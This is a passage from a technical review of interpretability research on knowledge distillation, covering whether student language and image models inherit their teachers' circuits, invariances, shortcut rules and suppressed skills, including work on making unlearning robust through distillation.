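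They also used direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component's output directly raises the right name's logit above the other name's. The largest contribution from any layer was 2.74 in GPT-2 and 0.017 in DistilGPT-2. Some of DistilGPT-2's heads had attention patterns fairly similar to those of GPT-2's name movers, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none of them selectively attended to the right name.

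The student kept most of GPT-2's ability on the greater-than task. It chose a later year on 87.3% of prompts, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2, and gave later years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855. The largest direct contributions came from L9H1 and the MLPs in layers 9 and 10 in GPT-2, and from L4H1 and the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 in the student. The attention patterns of L4H1 and L9H1 had a mean correlation of 0.945 and a median of 0.981. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student "actively remapped" the comparison head into its shallower stack.

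This is strong evidence that the two heads attend to the same tokens, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit survived. The researchers did not patch L4H1 on this task or trace the path from the year-encoding heads to it, and they acknowledge a full account would require both. Haskins and Adams provide some support from the number task, where they independently matched the same two heads and showed by ablation that both matter.

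Comparing whole layers also suggested partial preservation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka computed debiased CKA on 1,000 short stories, pairing layers first by number and then by relative depth.

| Depth in the student | CKA, same layer number | CKA, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |

They also applied SAEs trained on GPT-2 to both models' activations and correlated each feature's activity in the student with its activity in the teacher, a measure they call feature survival. Between layers with the same number, feature survival fell from 0.34 at layer 0 to 0.09 at layer 5. Between the student's layer 5 and GPT-2's layer 11, it was 0.53, and the features were about half as strong in the student as in the teacher. Even the 0.34 at layer 0 is low, given the almost perfect CKA there.

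### A score of 0.92 on a task the student fails

Because comparing circuits by hand is slow, Haskins and Adams proposed an alignment score that a program can compute. It first gives every head and MLP an influence *I*, the drop in logit difference when that component is ablated divided by the largest such drop in the same model. Components that don't reduce performance when ablated get an influence of zero. Each teacher component *c* is then paired with the most similar student component of the same type, π(*c*). For heads, the similarity *S* is the cosine between their average activations, and for MLPs it is the three-direction comparison described above. The score is

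$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} S\big(c,\pi(c)\big)\Big(1-\big|I_T(c)-I_S(\pi(c))\big|\Big)$$

where *N* is the number of teacher components and the subscripts *T* and *S* on the influence stand for teacher and student. The table gives the results for most of the pairs and tasks. The logit differences follow from the averages and gaps that Haskins and Adams report.

| Models | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
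|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Minitron | Factual questions | 3.24 | 2.53 | 0.981 |
| Llama, Minitron | Numbers as digits | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Numbers as digits | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Numbers as words | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | Indirect object | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |
| BERT, DistilBERT | Numbers as digits | 0.72 | −0.17 | 0.887 |
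| BERT, DistilBERT | Indirect object | 3.15 | 1.35 | 0.880 |
| GPT-2, DistilBERT | Numbers as digits | 6.12 | −0.17 | 0.765 |

On indirect object identification, DistilGPT-2 has a logit difference of −0.54, close to the −0.47 that Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured. It fails the task in both studies, yet its alignment score is 0.918, higher than the 0.880 for DistilBERT, which prefers the right name on average. DistilGPT-2's alignment score is also nearly the same for number sequences written as digits, which it can continue, and as words, which it can't.

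The main reason is that the formula gives every component equal weight. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and most of them have little to do with any one task. If a component has almost no influence in either model, the bracket is close to 1 and the component adds its full similarity to the total. Suppose all 156 similarities are 1, and ten components are crucial in the teacher while their matches do nothing in the student. The score is then 146/156, or 0.936, although the circuit may no longer work.

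The score also doesn't show whether the student's total influence is small or has the wrong sign. It divides each component's influence by the largest in the same model, so it compares only how influence is distributed within each model. Some student component always gets an influence of 1, even when no component contributes much to the right answer.

Haskins and Adams tested the score by adding random noise to the student's activations, and it fell as expected, levelling off at about 0.2. But noise changes the activations of every component, whereas a broken circuit may involve only a few. A more realistic floor is 0.765, the score for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which have different architectures and are not teacher and student. The score also depends on the sample. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on digits, it was 0.945 with 384 prompts and 0.865 with 100, a much larger gap than the reported confidence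 interval of about 0.001. However, the ranking of the three teacher-student pairs stayed the same across eight variations of the method.

Haskins and Adams recommend the score for choosing between students that perform about equally well, where a hidden failure is less of a concern. They also suggest comparing only the most influential components, to reduce computation. Doing that, or weighting each pair by its influence, would also help with the averaging problem.

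### Copied or remapped?

Hugging Face published the training code for its distilled models as *DistilBERT* (2019). The script that prepares DistilGPT-2 copies GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, in order, into the student's layers 0 to 5. It also copies the token and position embeddings and the final normalisation. The student's L4H1 therefore started distillation as an exact copy of the teacher's L9H1.

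The next table applies this list to every pair of GPT-2 heads that the two studies matched by role. The last column shows which teacher head each student head began as.

| Role | Matched teacher head | Student head | Copied from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relates numbers to earlier ones | L4H4 | L2H4 | L4H4 |
| Moves numbers | L7H11 | L3H11 | L7H11 |
| Successor and year comparison | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
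| Previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Induction | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10 |
| Name mover | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2 |
| Duplicate token | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |

Four of the seven student heads are copies of the teacher heads that Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched them with. The other three are copies of different teacher heads. The student's induction head is a copy of L7H10, which is also an induction head in GPT-2, and its name mover is a copy of L11H2, which is also a name mover. The duplicate-token head is a copy of L0H5, which the researchers do not list among the circuit heads, so a shared role does not explain that mismatch.

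The preserved head numbers are especially hard to explain as a result of learning from outputs. Swapping two heads within a layer, together with their weights, doesn't change the model's outputs, so the outputs contain no information about whether the successor head is number 1 or number 7. Even if the student put all four functions in the right layers, the chance of getting all four head numbers right would be 1 in 12⁴, or about 1 in 20,000.

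The same pattern appears across the whole model. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared attention patterns head by head, the mean cosine similarity was 0.894 between layers at the same relative depth and 0.631 between layers with the same number. In their CKA comparison, the layer pairs listed as having the same relative depth are exactly those in which the student's layer was initially copied from GPT-2's. They argue that the higher CKA in late layers under this pairing shows that the student compresses the teacher's computation into fewer steps. But the student's layer 5 started as a copy of GPT-2's layer 11, so we would expect it to resemble that layer more than it resembles GPT-2's layer 5, whatever the student learned later.

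Copying could also explain why some components are missing. L1H5 and MLP 8, the two teacher components without a counterpart in the student's number circuit, are in layers that the script doesn't copy. This could be a coincidence, since the script skips half of all layers, but there is no need to assume that distillation selected these components for removal. The apparent merging of MLPs 9 and 10 is less clear. The student's MLP 4 began as a copy of MLP 9 but ended up slightly more similar to MLP 10. It may have taken over some of MLP 10's function, or the two teacher layers may have been similar to begin with.

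Training changed the copied parts. Haskins and Adams compared the tokens that the teacher's and student's successor heads promote most strongly. The correct next number was among the top five on 87% of prompts for the teacher's head and 97% for the student's. The last number in the prompt was among the top five on 59% of prompts for the teacher's head, but only 4% for the student's. The student's head stayed in the same place but became more specialised. DistilGPT-2 was trained on both ordinary next-token prediction and the teacher's probabilities, so either could have caused the change.

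One result on the greater-than task doesn't easily fit the copying explanation. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that the student's L1H5 had a strong causal effect, with a patching score of 0.47, compared with 0.56 for L1H5 in GPT-2. The student's L1H5 was copied from the teacher's L2H5, so it may have learned a new role. Or patching many of the early heads might have a similar effect, because they all carry information about the starting year. The researchers report scores for only two heads, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

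*A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models* (Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues, 2021) reports that DistilBERT was initialised with the same six layers of its own teacher. Here, copying does not explain the matched heads. Haskins and Adams paired BERT's L4H2 with DistilBERT's L1H9, which was copied from BERT's L2H9, and BERT's L4H0 with DistilBERT's L0H0, which was copied from BERT's L0H0. Of the two matched MLP pairs, only the one linking BERT's layer 11 to DistilBERT's layer 5 follows the copying. Distillation may have reorganised DistilBERT more thoroughly, or the matches may be less reliable, since BERT performs poorly at the task and its components have less distinct roles. The ablation losses for the first head pair also differ greatly, 7% against 100%, which is a reason to doubt that the two heads do the same job.

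### Why the name circuit failed

Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that indirect object identification collapsed because 19 of its 26 heads are in GPT-2's layers 6 to 11, which a six-layer student doesn't have. They argue that a circuit survives if its computation fits into the student's depth. But layers 7, 9 and 11 were copied into the student. According to the list of copied layers, DistilGPT-2 started with 15 of the 26 heads, including at least one of every type.

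| Type of head | Heads in GPT-2 | Copied into the student | Position in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 3 | 3 | L0H1, L1H2, L2H11 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 1 | L0H10 |
| Induction | 5 | 2 | L3H2, L3H10 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 2 | L3H3, L3H9 |
| Name mover | 5 | 3 | L4H6, L4H9, L5H2 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 1 | L5H10 |
| Backup name mover | 5 | 3 | L4H0, L4H1, L5H9 |

This also affects how we should read their patching results. They patched the seven student heads with the same layer and head numbers as circuit heads in GPT-2, and found almost no effect. But five of these are copies of unrelated heads. For example, the student's L5H5, which they tested as an induction head, is a copy of GPT-2's L11H5. The only copied circuit heads they patched were L0H1 and L0H10.

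Their search for name movers has a similar weakness. It covered the 20 student components with the largest direct contributions and returned L0H1 and L1H6 as the closest matches, rather than any of the three copied name movers. Haskins and Adams identified one of those three, L5H2, as a loose match. It still attends to the right name, but much less strongly than the teacher's head does. They also found a weakened induction pattern and an almost unchanged previous-token head. So parts of the circuit survive in the student even though the whole circuit doesn't produce the right answer.

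The order of the copied heads may explain this, though neither study has tested it. In GPT-2, induction heads in layers 5 and 6 can pass information to S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. In the student, the copies of both types are all in layer 3. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the induction heads can't pass information to the S-inhibition heads, though the duplicate-token head in layer 0 still could. In the number circuit, by contrast, the three matched heads are in layers 2, 3 and 4, in their original order.

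If this is right, the name circuit failed because of which layers Hugging Face copied, not because six layers are too few. Li and colleagues trained a model that could be used to test this. Its six layers come from GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. This selection keeps one induction head, two S-inhibition heads and two name movers, and places them in consecutive layers, but it leaves out L7H11 and L9H1. We therefore expect this model to do better than DistilGPT-2 on indirect object identification and worse on the number and greater-than tasks, unless later training rebuilt the missing parts.

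### The same starting layers without a teacher

Li and colleagues also trained a model that is close to the control both circuit studies lack. It started with the same six GPT-2 layers as DistilGPT-2 but trained on ordinary web text without a teacher. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 44.5, slightly better than DistilGPT-2's 45.3, after 49 hours of training instead of 768. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on Wikipedia text, DistilGPT-2 did better, with a perplexity of 21.1 against 22.3.

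A student with copied layers can therefore recover about as much general language ability from ordinary text as from its teacher's probabilities. We don't know whether the same is true of its circuits, because neither circuit study included this model. If L4H1 still works as a successor head in this model, the copied weights and ordinary text are enough to explain why it does so in DistilGPT-2. If it doesn't, the teacher's outputs probably helped preserve that role in DistilGPT-2.

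Minitron also started with weights from its teacher. Its developers removed half of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, choosing which to keep by accuracy on a reasoning benchmark, and then distilled the remaining model on 94 billion tokens. Because all three students in these studies started with their teachers' weights, they can't show whether a student can learn a mechanism from outputs alone. To test that, researchers need students that start from random weights.

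## Does the student learn the teacher's rule or another rule with the same answers?

Students that start from random weights can learn some of a teacher's rules, including how it handles kinds of images they never train on. They do so most reliably when the teacher's outputs on the training data distinguish its rule from an easier one. These students learn little of a skill that the teacher's outputs don't show. Adding a penalty that pushes the student's components to resemble the teacher's also seems to transfer part of the mechanism.

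### Invariances acquired from a teacher

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The teacher was a ResNet50 convolutional network, and the students were smaller ResNet18 networks with random starting weights. The teacher had also trained on versions of the photographs with altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so it had learned to ignore such changes. The students saw only the ordinary photographs. The researchers then recoloured 50,000 test images and counted how often each model gave an image and its recoloured copy the same label. The teacher's two labels matched 92.5% of the time.

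| What the student matched | Colour-invariant teacher | Ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no teacher) | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Output probabilities | 82.1% | 74.0% |
| Final features | 79.4% | 71.3% |
| A middle layer | 72.2% | 72.4% |

Students that matched the output probabilities closed about half of the gap to the teacher. The control, an ordinary teacher, shows that distillation alone accounts for less than 3 of the 11 points gained. Matching a middle layer had almost no effect, perhaps because the layers after it could still work differently.

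Students also inherited some of their teachers' mistakes. Ojha and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that the network VGG19 would misclassify them. These images fooled an independent VGG11 in 62.3% of cases and a VGG11 distilled from VGG19 in 69.7%. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled the two VGG11s almost equally often (69.0% and 70.5%), so distillation had not simply made the student easier to fool in general.

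In another experiment, Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to classify gender from faces but gave it no images of one racial group. A student trained on a different set of faces without the teacher was about equally accurate for all groups. When the same kind of student also learned from the teacher, its overall accuracy rose, but it improved less on the group missing from the teacher's data.

They explain these results in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one answer to another. Consider a linear classifier that computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* from *m* inputs and answers yes if the score is positive. A student that learns from labels only has to put each example on the correct side of the boundary, which many choices of *w* and *b* can do. A student that matches the teacher's scores has to solve

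$$w_S\cdot x_i+b_S=w_T\cdot x_i+b_T$$

for every training example. With *m* + 1 sufficiently independent examples, the only solution is the teacher's own weights, so the student will also agree with the teacher on inputs it has never seen.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, but Ojha and colleagues found a similar effect in them. They trained a teacher on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it into a student using only the grey digits. Accuracy on coloured digits was 91.8% for the distilled student and 72.9% for a student trained without a teacher. Distillation also raised the overlap between the student's and teacher's decision regions on coloured digits from 0.416 to 0.671.

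The effect was much weaker when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. Colour invariance barely improved, and images that fooled the teacher were no more likely to fool the distilled student. Distillation increased the CKA similarity between the student's layers and the teacher's when both were ResNets, but not when the teacher was a transformer. The CKA comparison used only 100 images, which inflates the scores, but it should inflate the independent student's score too.

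More recently, *What Do Students Learn?* (Kang and Kim, 2026) found a similar resemblance between features. It compared ResNet18 students with a larger ResNet152 teacher and with independent ResNet18 networks, which were trained without a teacher. Kang and Kim extracted the main directions of variation in each network's final features and grouped directions that were active on the same images. Students shared 170 of these features with the teacher, while independent networks shared 96 with it. Students also used about as many features per image as the teacher (60 and 59), compared with 71 for independent networks. These counts come from correlations, so they don't show that a shared feature plays the same causal role in both networks.

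### When an easier cue gives the same answer

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, define a mechanism by how a model responds to counterfactual changes. Suppose an image is generated from a list of underlying properties *z*, such as an object's shape and its background. A model *f* uses the set of properties *I* if its output stays the same whenever those properties do, whatever happens to the others:

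$$f(g(z'))=f(g(z))\quad\text{whenever } z'_I=z_I$$

Here *g* turns the properties into an image. A model uses the background if its answer changes when only the background does. Two models that respond differently to such changes must compute their answers differently. But this definition concerns only behaviour, so models with different circuits could still respond alike.

To apply the definition, Wu and colleagues built images with up to three cues to the class: a photograph, an attached picture of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position depends on the class. They trained teachers and students on every combination of cues. All the networks were ResNet18s, so a student could have started with its teacher's weights, but the main text of the paper doesn't specify the starting weights.

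When the box was informative in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student learned to use it with almost 100% accuracy and ignored the photograph. The teacher also preferred the box, so this result alone doesn't show that the student learned a different rule. The evidence is stronger when the student's data contained clothing pictures that agreed with the box. The student could then learn to produce the teacher's answers from the clothing, a cue the teacher had not learned, although the teacher had used the box.

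A second task used strings of bits. Some bits selected one of several groups, and the label depended on whether that group contained an odd number of ones. The teacher learned only this hard rule. In a chosen fraction of the student's training examples, the student could also get the label from a shortcut, which was to check whether exactly one of two extra bits was a one. Wu and colleagues tested students on strings where only the hard rule worked. Students learned the hard rule as long as the shortcut failed on some training examples, though they took longer when it failed less often. If the shortcut always worked, they never learned the hard rule. The results were the same for a small transformer and a simpler network.

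Jacobian matching gives the student more information about the rule. The Jacobian *J*(*x*) is the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and it shows how each output would change if we changed each input slightly. The method adds this penalty to the distillation loss:

$$\big\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\big\|_F^2$$

Matching the teacher's derivatives could help when two cues, *h* and *c*, are always equal in the training data. If the teacher computes *f* = *h* and the student computes *f* = *c*, their outputs on that data are identical, so ordinary distillation has no error to correct. But the teacher's derivatives with respect to (*h*, *c*) are (1, 0) and the student's are (0, 1), so derivative matching gives a penalty of 2.

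The penalty is closely related to adding noise to the inputs. If ε is small random noise with variance σ² in each coordinate, and the two networks already nearly agree at *x*, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\|f_S(x+\varepsilon)-f_T(x+\varepsilon)\|^2\approx\|f_S(x)-f_T(x)\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_S(x)-J_T(x)\|_F^2$$

Matching Jacobians is therefore like asking the teacher about many slightly altered inputs, including ones where the cues no longer agree.

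In the experiments, Jacobian matching helped less than this argument suggests. Students learned the hard rule for bit strings in fewer steps, but still failed to learn it when the shortcut always worked. On images, the effect was subtle, and students mostly just learned less from cues that appeared only in their own data. This is possibly because a confident classifier's probabilities hardly change when the input changes slightly, so the teacher's and student's Jacobians are both close to zero. Replacing a whole clothing picture is also a much larger change than a derivative describes.

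Wu and colleagues also tried matching final features with a contrastive loss, which trains the student to produce features that can be paired with the teacher's for the same image. This loss suppressed the box cue more strongly and gave the lowest KL divergence from the teacher, but reduced accuracy by around 40%. They caution against generalising from either result, because the effects depend on the dataset.

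### How far the findings conflict

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they use different standards. Ojha and colleagues ask whether a distilled student is more like the teacher than an independent student is, while Wu and colleagues ask whether it relies on the same cues as the teacher. If distillation closes half the gap in colour invariance between an independent student and the teacher, the student has inherited some of the teacher's invariance by the first standard but doesn't fully share its rule by the second.

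The linear argument also explains why a student can fail to learn the teacher's rule. Recovering the teacher's weights requires enough independent examples, and there aren't enough when two cues always agree. In the example with *h* and *c*, every student whose weights on the two cues add up to 1 matches the teacher on all the training data. Training then tends to favour the easier cue. One example in which the cues disagree is enough to determine the weights. This fits the results on bit strings, where students learned the hard rule unless the shortcut always worked.

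Students in the photograph experiment became less sensitive to colour without seeing any recoloured images, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in colour and lighting. The teacher's probabilities for these photographs therefore contain some information about whether colour and lighting matter. Artificial cues that agree perfectly don't provide this information.

Newer studies support parts of both accounts. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) found that when the distillation images contained artificial misleading cues, the accuracy of simple methods on test images fell almost to chance. A method that aligned the student more closely with the teacher's prediction strategy remained accurate.

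The student's size also matters. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) added a feature to network-traffic data that indicated the correct class 90% of the time. Giving that feature a wrong value reduced the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by 0.103 for a teacher with 2.3 million parameters. The scores of models with 101,000 parameters fell by 0.185 to 0.196, whether or not they had learned from the teacher. Researchers who compare only a large teacher with a small student could therefore mistake an effect of size for an effect of distillation. A difference in size can't explain the results of Wu and colleagues, whose students had the same architecture as their teachers.

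### A suppressed skill stays behind

Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular skill while keeping its other abilities. Existing methods often suppress the skill without removing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses these suppressed skills to test whether a student acquires structure that its teacher's outputs don't show.

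They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. The distillation loss fell close to zero for both, so both students behaved almost exactly like a model that had never learned Korean.

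When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the students on Korean text for 500 steps, the student that had started with bilingual weights learned Korean quickly. The student that had started with random weights was about as slow as the English model. They found the same difference in 300-million-parameter models that had learned arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division. The students had the same architecture, teacher and training data, so the hidden advantage must have come from the starting weights.

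Developers who want to remove a skill rarely have a model that never learned it, so Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to the original models. The next table shows the results of one method, MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given the unwanted material.

| Skill | Before | After MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Korean (loss, nats per token) | 3.47 | 12.38 |
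| English (loss, nats per token) | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Multiplication and division (accuracy) | 86.8% | 1.3% |
| Addition and subtraction (accuracy) | 87.5% | 79.5% |

A loss of 12.38 is almost what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Yet the skills returned quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the suppressed models on Korean or on multiplication and division.

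They then distilled each suppressed model into a student with the same architecture and random starting weights. The training data still included the unwanted material, but the teacher's outputs on it contained little useful information. The students kept the wanted skills and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained without the unwanted material. The researchers tried ten learning rates for each model and judged it by the one that restored the unwanted skill fastest.

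The benefit was smaller when suppression had worked less well. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts activations on unwanted material, left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and reduced its accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%. The student was still harder to retrain than this teacher. Students can also inherit damage that unlearning does to other skills. In *DUET* (2026), a student that learned from an excessively unlearned teacher lost much of its general knowledge too.

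Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. The student starts as a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is the weights, *N* is random noise, α sets how much of the original weights to remove, and β scales the noise. They then distilled the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted skills or had used all the pretraining data once. More damage made the unwanted skill harder to relearn but required more training to repair. Resistance to relearning improved noticeably at α = 0.2 for Korean, but only from about 0.55 for arithmetic. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the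 compute.

Most of these students started with little noise. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the starting weights are 0.4 times the teacher's plus 0.06 times the noise, so the student begins mainly as a shrunken copy of the teacher. Much of the hidden skill therefore probably disappears during the long repair, not when the noise is added. Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work.

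They used that version to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a model that had not been trained for the experiment. With α = 0.25, the knowledge became harder to relearn, but accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. The researchers attribute these losses to limited training, since they used only 300 million tokens to repair a model originally trained on 2 trillion. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off in this test.

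These results suggest that a student that starts from random weights tends not to inherit structure that its teacher's outputs don't express. The evidence is indirect, because Lee and colleagues measured how fast skills returned and didn't look for the circuits behind them. A student that starts with its teacher's layers, as DistilGPT-2 did, could still keep such structure. A skill can also be expressed in small probabilities that never affect the top answer, as when Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s without seeing one. Hiding a skill from the teacher's text may therefore not stop a student trained on the full probabilities from learning it.

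### Training the student to match a circuit

Since matching outputs leaves the mechanism partly open, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, add a loss for selected attention heads:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{(h,k)}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}(X_h,Y_k)\big)$$

The task loss trains the student to give the teacher's answers. The sum is over matched pairs of a student head *h* and a teacher head *k*, whose activations at the last token of each prompt are *X* and *Y*. The researchers update only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of its heads.

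To match the heads, they ablate each one and measure the model's accuracy. They subtract the result from the student's original accuracy, even when the ablated head belongs to the teacher, and pair heads with the closest differences. The student's original accuracy then cancels:

$$\big|(P_S-P_S^{-h})-(P_S-P_T^{-k})\big|=\big|P_T^{-k}-P_S^{-h}\big|$$

where *P* is accuracy and the superscript marks the ablated head. In effect, the method pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate, not heads whose removal causes an equal loss. For example, if the student scores 0.68 and the teacher 0.85, a student head whose removal costs 2 points matches a teacher head whose removal costs 19.

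The teachers were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, and the students were pretrained Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Meta says it made its Llama models of these sizes by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and training the pruned models partly on larger models' outputs. The students may therefore have shared some of the teachers' structure from the start.

In the entity tracking task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In the theory of mind task, the model works out what a character believes when the character may not have seen everything that happened. The table shows accuracy on both tasks.

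| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and random head pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
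| Answers and matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Matching student heads to teacher heads improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points over the best output-only training. Matching random pairs seriously hurt accuracy, so the choice of pairs matters, even though the rule used to choose them was crude. The advantage over matching whole layers was statistically significant in every case except the 3B student on beliefs. The significance tests account for variation between test questions, but not between training runs.

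Higher accuracy doesn't show that the student uses the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1B student on new box prompts.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Answers and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between matched heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of heads' causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

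The higher CKA is weak evidence because the loss directly rewards it, though the increase is specific to the matched pairs. CKA between unmatched heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The attention result is more informative, but it covers only three pairs of heads.

The causal measure is the strongest evidence. Wadhwa and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a head's effect along a particular route through the model. Heads that mattered more in the teacher also tended to matter more in the student after circuit distillation. This goes beyond similar activations, but it doesn't establish a shared circuit, because two heads can be equally important while doing different things. The test also covers only the heads that fetch the answer at the end, in one student on one task. They didn't test whether the earlier steps of the circuit match or whether an intervention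 developed on the teacher works on the student.

Later methods try to avoid matching individual heads. *KDFP* (2026) leaves attention heads out of its loss because heads in a pretrained student may already have specialised differently from the teacher's. *OPMD* (2026) trains small projectors that feed the teacher's intermediate activations into the student's later layers. It evaluates the projectors by the resulting outputs, which tests whether the student can use the information rather than whether the activations look alike.

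*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) trains students to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher at the points where the teacher makes a decision. The method combines attention over each model's most important heads, so it doesn't need to match heads one to one. The task was to assign diagnosis codes to hospital records, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. One student was SmolLM3-3B, a pretrained model from another family.

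Saha Roy copied the activations of the student's most important attention heads into a run on another patient's record and measured how much of the choice between two similar codes this restored. The restored share was 0.416 before training, 0.476 to 0.532 after ordinary text distillation, and 0.771 with the attention loss. The gain disappeared when the loss used unselected teacher heads. The gain over text distillation was only 0.027 for Qwen3-4B, a student from the teacher's own family that already scored well on this measure.

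The attention loss concentrated the decision in fewer heads, which makes it easier to examine, but did not measurably improve the choice of codes. Three other measures of the mechanism also did not distinguish these students from those trained only on text. Saha Roy does not claim that the method copies the teacher's algorithm.

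## What does a student take from teacher-written text when it starts from different weights?

A student can learn a teacher's habits from text alone, even when it started from unrelated weights. Researchers have repeatedly shown this for behaviour, and they have found internal changes in students trained on another model's text. However, most of the internal studies compare the student with its own starting weights and don't examine the teacher's internals. They show what training changed in the student, but not whether the result resembles the teacher.

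### What changes in a student that learns to reason

Before they answer, reasoning models write a long passage of working in which they check results and try other approaches. DeepSeek-R1 learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own answers are correct. Its students learned it from text that R1 wrote. Each student started as an ordinary pretrained Qwen or Llama model, called its base model.

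Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three of the Qwen students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with their base models. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reads both models' activations and describes them with a single list of features. Each feature *k* has one level of activity but two directions, *d*ᴮ in the base model and *d*ˢ in the student. The relative size of the directions gives a score:

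$$\text{score}_k=\frac{\|d^{S}_k\|_1}{\|d^{B}_k\|_1+\|d^{S}_k\|_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and a score near 1 means only the student has it. Most of the 32,768 features scored close to 0.5. The features most specific to the students included one for noticing a possible mistake, often with the word "Wait", and one for verifying a result. Adding a single feature's direction to a student's activations could make it reason at great length about 5 − 1.

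Baek and Tegmark also ablated features that scored above 0.5 and were often active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The logits of those words fell sharply in the student but hardly changed in the base model. Part of this difference comes from how the features were selected. A feature that scores above 0.5 is larger in the student, so ablating it removes more from the student's activations. The crosscoder's training loss also penalises the size of the feature's direction in each model. This can shrink a feature that is weak in the base model to nothing there, making it look new in the student.

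At least one direction involved in the student's reasoning was already present in its base model before training on the teacher's text. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the student R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same reasoning text. For each model, they averaged the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a change of course and subtracted the overall average. Adding the base model's vector to the student's activations made the student write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and worked about as well as adding the student's own vector. Neither vector had this effect in the base model.

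The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so they are about 42 degrees apart, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be almost perpendicular. The base model's vector doesn't simply promote the word "wait". It is also active in many places where the student doesn't backtrack, so it is probably only one of several signals. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant, and that fine-tuning taught the student to respond to it by backtracking.

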